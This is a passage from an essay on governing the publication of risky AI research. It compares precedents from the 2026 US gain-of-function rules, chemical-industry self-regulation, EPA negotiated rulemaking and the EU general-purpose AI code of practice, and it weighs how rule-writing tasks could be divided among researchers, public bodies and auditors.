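| Work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Banned |
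| Work that could potentially lead to one of those outcomes and cause such harm | Allowed only after a central body reviews it to make sure it does not belong in the banned group |
| Life-science research abroad involving countries, institutions or people "of concern" | Banned |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |
| Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents | Not banned, unless it involves one of those countries, institutions or people |

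The lead researcher still judges first whether a project could fall into either gain-of-function category. The researcher must put that judgement in writing, and the institution must confirm it. If a project unexpectedly produces banned research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The central body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their projects raise no concern. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Few AI conference checklists expose researchers to a comparable risk of being caught breaking the rules.

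The rules on publication are much weaker. Authors must describe their precautions and the review their research received if a journal asks them to identify work covered by the policy. But the policy only suggests that journals consider special review procedures. ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to impede publishing. The government is therefore trying to stop the most dangerous experiments before they produce a paper, as Berg and his colleagues did in 1974.

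Another NIH plan could undermine even the voluntary part. The agency wants to require the researchers it funds to post papers publicly by the time they submit them to a journal, according to UA.News' *US NIH proposes mandatory preprints for funded researchers*. Unless the NIH exempts dual-use work, a paper could already be public when a journal starts its special review.

Scientists' reactions to the 2026 policy were mixed. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter controls, worried that officials could make it anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", as Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy, including the decision not to rely on a fixed list.

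Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning useful research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today (2026) what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table".

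Gronvall's comment comes closest to defensiveness, because it is about the government's motives. But she may have good grounds for suspicion, and the others raised objections that officials could answer by clarifying the wording, paying for training or explaining how they choose reviewers. Lipsitch's view is especially hard to attribute to a dislike of outside control, since he had been asking for such control.

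Researchers may still influence how the policy works. In *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH promised to work with them on guidance due within 120 days of the policy, by 17 November. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed no NIH guidance on the policy, so scientists knew the penalties but did not yet know exactly how officials would interpret the rules. Research that the NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained paused.

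### What carries over to AI

Szilard's idea of registering a discovery before delaying its publication would suit AI research. A conference could record when it received a paper, keep the paper confidential, and later confirm who had the result first. Authors would then have less reason to rush to publish a dangerous method. This would help a doctoral student more than a company, because a company may care less about credit than about selling a product before its rivals do.

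Breit's committee would be harder to copy. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and few laboratories could do the experiments. AI researchers can post papers and models online themselves, and several groups had reproduced GPT-2 within months. The war also helped Breit, because physicists who disagreed about secrecy in 1939 accepted it once German troops overran France. AI researchers have no comparable event to settle their disagreements.

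When Kurchatov noticed that fission papers had stopped appearing, he could guess the reason because physicists normally published everything. AI companies already withhold many results for commercial reasons, so outsiders can infer less from a missing paper. But a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject might still attract attention. Delaying a few details would reveal less than withholding every paper on that subject.

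In 2012, the bird flu board struggled to restrict details because no checks were ready and nobody could quickly decide who should receive them. AI laboratories are better placed to make this decision, since several already vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. They could use similar checks to share a sensitive method with people working on defences, but they would have to prepare the checks before anyone needed them.

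The NIH could apply the Asilomar recommendations widely because it paid for much of the research. AI has no equivalent funder. A government could attach conditions to university grants, but a company training a model with its own money could ignore them. Biology has a similar gap, because the 2026 policy encourages but does not require institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures.

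Containment is another difference. Cambridge could inspect a laboratory and require equipment to keep microbes inside. AI developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a city can't protect its residents by regulating only local laboratories. The closest equivalent to a sealed laboratory is a model that people can use only through a monitored interface, but this stops working if someone steals or publishes the weights.

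AI also makes it harder to decide when research becomes dangerous. Under the 2026 policy, scientists may use federal money to develop software that designs new biological agents, but the rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make one that could be dangerous. The protein designers' firmest commitment also applies at the step from design to production, when someone buys the DNA. This leaves researchers free to improve their tools, but it doesn't stop them from publishing software that someone else could use in a laboratory that has no federal funding. For now, the policy leaves that problem to a group of officials who will monitor developments in AI and biology.

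## What is gained and lost when researchers write the rules

The biologists at Asilomar knew how to contain microbes, but the people living near the laboratories had to demand inspections themselves, through the Cambridge review board. AI researchers who draft publication guidelines also know the work better than anyone else, but they have their careers and employers to consider, and any harm from published research would mostly fall on other people.

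### Self-interest and the pretext problem

AI companies can profit from publishing research and from withholding it. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that published findings help a laboratory attract investors and talented researchers. But a published method also helps its competitors. If a company's staff write the guideline, they may make it too loose for results the company wants to advertise and too strict for results it wants to keep secret.

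Crootof describes a "pretext problem", in which an organisation exaggerates a risk to justify keeping something secret for its own benefit. This excuse becomes more useful as a field more widely accepts safety as a reason to withhold research.

Companies have a commercial motive to restrict what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had tightened its vetting of papers to protect its lead (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Some papers were held under a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine Google releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most language models, if they were written today (Slashdot,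 *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers also said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

The scientists described the motive as commercial, so this is not an example of a company using safety as a pretext. The public loses little protection when a company keeps a training method secret, but the last detail is worrying because people who rely on a model cannot prepare for weaknesses that the company keeps secret.

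Crootof replies that researchers can withhold a system and still explain what it can do and why they are withholding it. Others can then judge whether the reasons are credible and criticise those that are not. OpenAI opened itself to this kind of criticism when it explained why it was withholding GPT-2. But outsiders cannot criticise a decision they have never heard of, and most unpublished papers are never announced.

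Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories. If an outside auditor could read a sample of these findings, a laboratory would find it harder to hide an embarrassing result by citing safety. They also recommend that boards with members from safety and security teams review catastrophic risks. Such a board would know the research well, but if all its members worked for the laboratory, it would not solve the problem of safety being used as a pretext for withholding results.

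### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried writing its own rules long before AI companies did. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, the programme did not require outside checks of these assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

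King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same industry. Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

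That second finding is uncertain. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped. Their explanation is that a badly run company could join to look like a well-run one and then do very little. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified such weaknesses and argued for a more effective approach to regulating the industry.

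Later research supports the finding on pollution but also suggests that the programme reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using methods meant to correct for the kind of company that joins. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they found that it cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a smaller reduction, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

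One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's plant and kills its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI researchers may behave similarly. Those who build AI agents that attack computers usually take care to prevent accidents in their own experiments, but rarely report a concrete countermeasure against misuse by others. Rules researchers write for themselves may therefore work better for dangers they share, such as an experiment that damages their own network, than for harm to strangers.

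In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that companies at first resisted his and Lenox's criticism of the programme, but later brought in outside inspectors and a way to discipline members. His later research suggests that these changes helped. He concludes that successful programmes need penalties, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. AI conferences can penalise authors by rejecting their papers, but have mostly relied on them to assess themselves.

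### The people who are missing

Drafters tend to overlook the interests of people who are not represented in the drafting. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) negotiated a rule on cleaner petrol with carmakers, fuel companies and environmental groups. One report called the result "nearly litigation-proof". According to Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, nobody in the negotiations had represented the companies that deliver fuel by tanker, and the final rule made them liable if the fuel they carried did not meet the standard. Their trade association sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule.

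The tanker companies could afford lawyers, but someone who loses their savings to a caller with a cloned voice will probably never find out which paper made the cloning possible, let alone sue over the guideline that allowed it to be published.

Drafters cannot identify the individual victims of a method before anyone has used it, but they can invite people who already deal with similar harm, such as fraud investigators, election officials and groups that support victims of harassment. They may also need to pay these participants. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, report that environmental organisations and similar groups found it harder than large companies did to decide whether to join EPA negotiations. Smaller, poorer groups also said they had lacked resources during the talks, though this did not seem to give their richer opponents undue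 influence over the rules.

### Consensus and the least cautious group

A committee that needs everyone's agreement can adopt only what its most reluctant member will accept. *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* lists this among at least six problems with making rules by consensus. Another is that people choose problems they can agree on over problems that matter. *Building Sector-Based Consensus* (Coglianese and Allen, 2003) found that this happened in the EPA's Common Sense Initiative, which sought consensus within industrial sectors. When the work stalled, participants turned to training manuals and case studies. The protein designers' commitments may be another example, since they are firm on buying DNA but loose on releasing software.

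A weak agreement can still be worth having if everyone joins it, because a single release can undo everyone else's restraint. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several groups discover the same harmful method, and each honestly tries to judge whether publishing it would do more good than harm. Some will misjudge it, and if even one group is too optimistic and publishes, the method becomes public even though the others held it back.

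If each of ten groups has a 10% chance of publishing, each has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one publishes, even though no group is especially reckless.

| Chance that each group publishes | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
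| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

These figures hold only if the groups decide independently. Real researchers read the same arguments and watch what others do, as the groups that replicated GPT-2 did, so the risk is probably lower than the table shows. But Wasil and colleagues warn that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are very careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to release a powerful model.

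Suppose nine groups each have a 10% chance of publishing the method and a tenth has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one group publishes it is 81%. If the nine adopt a guideline that cuts their chance to 1% each, and the tenth ignores it, the overall chance is still 54%. The drafters therefore need the tenth group more than any other, so it can demand a weaker guideline in return for joining.

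Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If each of ten committee members has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good rule, the same calculation gives a 65% chance that the rule fails. A majority vote avoids this, and the American biosecurity board decided its advice on Fouchier's bird flu paper that way. But a company that loses a vote on a voluntary guideline can leave.

The curse gives researchers a reason to hold back when in doubt, especially since they can publish later but cannot take a publication back. Crootof warns against taking this too far. Nobody can rule out every future misuse, so a field that always waited for certainty would also block useful research.

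### Speed

The Partnership on AI took about two years to consult the field and publish its white paper, while OpenAI went from announcing GPT-2 to releasing the whole model in nine months. A guideline that names particular models or capabilities could be out of date before its drafters agree on it.

Writing rules without the people they affect is not necessarily quicker. The EPA's major rules took an average of three years in the late 1980s, and most were not negotiated with affected parties. Rushing can also cause problems, as it did for authors when USENIX Security introduced its mandatory ethics section. It may be better to spend time agreeing on a procedure, such as who reviews a dangerous paper and how quickly they must answer, and to leave the list of dangerous capabilities to a small group that can update it every few months.

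### Unpopular rules that work

Researchers may resist a rule that would do a lot of good, as the chemical companies first resisted criticism of their programme. But a rule can still work despite resistance. In the voting experiment at Brown University, the fine had most of its benefit even when the computer imposed it.

A rule depends more on researchers' goodwill when outsiders can't check whether it has been followed. Only the authors know whether they have honestly described the worst misuse they can think of, and resentful authors can easily leave it out. But anyone can see whether a laboratory has posted a model's weights online, so outsiders can more safely impose a rule on releasing weights than one on describing risks.

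The drafters should still listen to complaints, because some, like the one about industry researchers who have no ethics board, reveal a mistake in the rule.

### Negotiated rulemaking

American federal agencies have tried to combine their own authority with the knowledge of the people they regulate. An agency normally drafts a rule and then invites comments. In negotiated rulemaking, it first forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, which meets in public to negotiate a text that everyone can accept. If the committee succeeds, the agency usually proposes that text and invites comments on it. The agreement is not binding (Congressional Research Service, 2006), so the agency keeps the final say.

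Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits. Coglianese checked all 35 rules that agencies had completed through negotiation by the end of 1996, out of more than 47,000 final rules. The negotiated rules took an average of 835 days. The quickest, on drawbridges in Chicago, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years.

Negotiation appears to have saved the EPA little time, if any. The agency's 12 finished negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days, about three months less than the 1,108 days for its major rules in general. But Coglianese started counting when the agency announced the negotiations, which probably left out several months of preparation. If the EPA had also finished its three pending negotiated rules at the end of 1996, the average would have risen to 1,129 days. The median was also lower for the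 12 finished rules, at 777 days compared with 872 for major rules in general, but this difference also disappears when the pending rules are included.

Negotiation did not prevent lawsuits either. People challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for its rules overall, according to Coglianese. Sometimes those who sued had been left out of the negotiations. The EPA used a less formal negotiation to reach a widely praised agreement to cut air pollution at the Grand Canyon, but irrigation districts that had not taken part sued unsuccessfully because they expected their electricity bills to rise.

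Philip Harter, a longtime advocate of negotiated rulemaking, objected that Coglianese had badly measured how long rulemaking took and had treated very different lawsuits alike. Harter also thought negotiated rules were better. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) defended his methods and replied that Harter had no credible evidence that the rules were better.

Freeman and Langbein thought both sides had concentrated on the wrong benefits. They drew on a study that asked participants in negotiated and conventional EPA rulemaking about their experience. Those who had negotiated reported learning more and getting better rules, and two-thirds thought they had substantially affected the outcome. They were also more satisfied, even after the researchers allowed for how much each person's organisation gained from the rule. Still, 95% of them named something they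 disliked about the process.

This is some of the best evidence that co-drafting makes a real rule more acceptable, but only to the people who took part. The study did not ask anyone like the irrigation districts, and participants' opinions cannot show whether companies obeyed the rules more closely. For AI, it suggests that co-drafting is worthwhile for a conference that wants to learn from researchers and win their support, but of little use to one that mainly wants to save time.

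### Responsive regulation

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another way to combine self-regulation with outside authority. A regulator starts with advice and persuasion. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator warns it, then fines it, and finally takes away its licence. If the company starts cooperating, the regulator eases off. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing first loses the goodwill of companies that want to behave well, but that other companies will exploit a regulator who can only persuade.

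In one version of self-regulation, a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in negotiations, to stop the regulator and the company from quietly becoming too friendly.

The American nuclear power industry has an arrangement like this. Its association inspects plants and can pass its findings to the government regulator. King and Lenox note that it had done so twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care had no such backing in its early years. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that industries often regulate themselves partly to keep the government away. The threat of government action may therefore be what makes them take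 their own rules seriously.

An AI laboratory could similarly write its own release policy, get a regulator to approve it, and let auditors check a sample of its decisions. Minor failures, such as a thin risk assessment, would lead to advice, then to penalties if they continued. But starting with advice makes sense only when a first mistake would be tolerable. A laboratory that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot undo the damage after a warning, so the regulator would need the power to block the most dangerous releases in advance.

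### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union has tried a joint design on a much larger scale. Its AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. The code covers models, not the publication of research, but many of the same companies would have to follow a guideline on releasing AI research, and drafting the code raised the same questions about who should take part.

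The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including model providers, other businesses, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office, rather than the participants, chaired four working groups and prepared each draft, according to *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Participants could question the chairs at meetings and sent 354 written responses to the first draft, the Commission reports in *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

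Model providers had better access than most. The European Commission promised them separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, because the code was mainly for them. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the Commission promised to share summary minutes with all participants. By the third draft, the chairs were planning to invite civil society groups to discussions as well, according to *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

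Hearing more from providers made practical sense because they know how their models work. But anyone outside those workshops could reasonably wonder what the companies had asked for. When the code was ready, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The chairs kept control of the text, however, so the process was closer to a very thorough consultation than to co-design.

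Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that the code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It took just over nine months, much less than the average negotiated rule in America. It probably helped that the chairs did not need everyone to agree.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, complaining of legal uncertainties and of measures that went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the rest "overreach", and that no Chinese company was among the early signatories. But 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to Kroet (2025).

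Companies had reasons to sign besides the consultation. Those that refused still had to obey the AI Act and prove their compliance some other way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The arrangement resembles responsive regulation, with a cooperative route for companies that want it and the law for everyone else. A purely voluntary publication guideline would have no law behind it, so its drafters should not expect the same response.

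### State review before publication

The strongest form of outside control would require researchers to get the state's permission to publish. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, considers how this might work. He assumes that countries have agreed to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans and to ban research that would bring it closer. He leaves open which research the ban would cover.

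Organisations likely to do such research would register their plans with an international authority before starting and submit their results before publishing. Software could do much of the checking to save time. Registration would catch researchers about to break the rules by accident and leave deliberate offenders with fewer excuses.

A single authority would also remove the unilateralist's curse, because groups could no longer decide separately whether to publish. But its mistakes would apply to everyone. Suppose ten groups have each made the same harmless and useful discovery, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly withholding it. The chance that all ten withhold it is one in ten billion. If one authority decides for all of them and is just as likely to be wrong, the chance that the discovery is withheld is 10%.

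Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could misuse measures like these for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Badly designed restrictions could also damage research that nobody meant to restrict. These fears are realistic, given Aidinoff and Kaiser's account of how American officials used nuclear secrecy to silence critics. Computer scientists who now develop their code in public would have to stop in high-risk areas. An authority that collected every dangerous result would be an obvious target for spies.

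The review would also miss people who never submitted their work. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in two well-known models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a powerful type of AI chip. No known method could find every group with so little equipment, so he relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Pre-publication review would mostly restrain organisations already inclined to obey the law. These drawbacks might be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but they would be hard to justify for research that makes spam more convincing.

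### Dividing the work

Crootof suggests that different institutions may need to assess different kinds of harm, because each has its own strengths. The same reasoning applies to the separate tasks within one decision. Researchers know what a model can do, but that knowledge does not determine how much risk the public should accept or make them good judges of their own colleagues. A guideline could assign these tasks to different people.

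| Job | Who would do it | What would count against this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Supply technical facts | Researchers, including some from outside the team | Outside specialists predict misuse just as accurately without them |
| Set the acceptable risk | A public body that includes people likely to bear the harm | It reaches the same decisions as researchers would, but more slowly |
| Enforce the rule | Independent auditors who can impose penalties or refer cases to a regulator | Authors disclose less to them than to colleagues, and the auditors do not find what is missing |

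If a laboratory built a model that could copy a voice from a few seconds of sound, its researchers would report how convincing the copies are, how much a rival would have to spend to build the same thing, and whether a detector can recognise the copies. The public body, whose members would include bank fraud investigators, would already have decided how good detection must be before anyone releases such a model. An auditor would repeat some of the tests and check that the laboratory followed the decision.

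The jobs overlap, because a researcher who reports that a model adds "no significant risk" has already decided what counts as significant. To limit this, the public body could choose the questions and ask for measurements, such as the share of listeners who were fooled. It would need technical advice to choose sensible questions, and the pairs of philosophers and security researchers at USENIX Security are one model for providing it.

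A large conference could test part of this arrangement by randomly assigning each paper that reviewers had flagged for possible misuse to one of two panels. One panel would consist only of researchers. The other would include people who deal with the harm, and would receive a factual report from researchers before deciding. The conference would add some papers whose danger was already well understood, without telling either panel which they were.

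The conference could then compare how many dangerous papers each panel cleared, how many harmless ones it held up, and how long it took. To test whether authors were less candid with outsiders, the conference would have to tell authors which kind of panel they would face before they wrote their risk statements. If the mixed panel didn't catch more of the dangerous papers than the other panel did, and authors disclosed less to it, the conference should leave these decisions to researchers.
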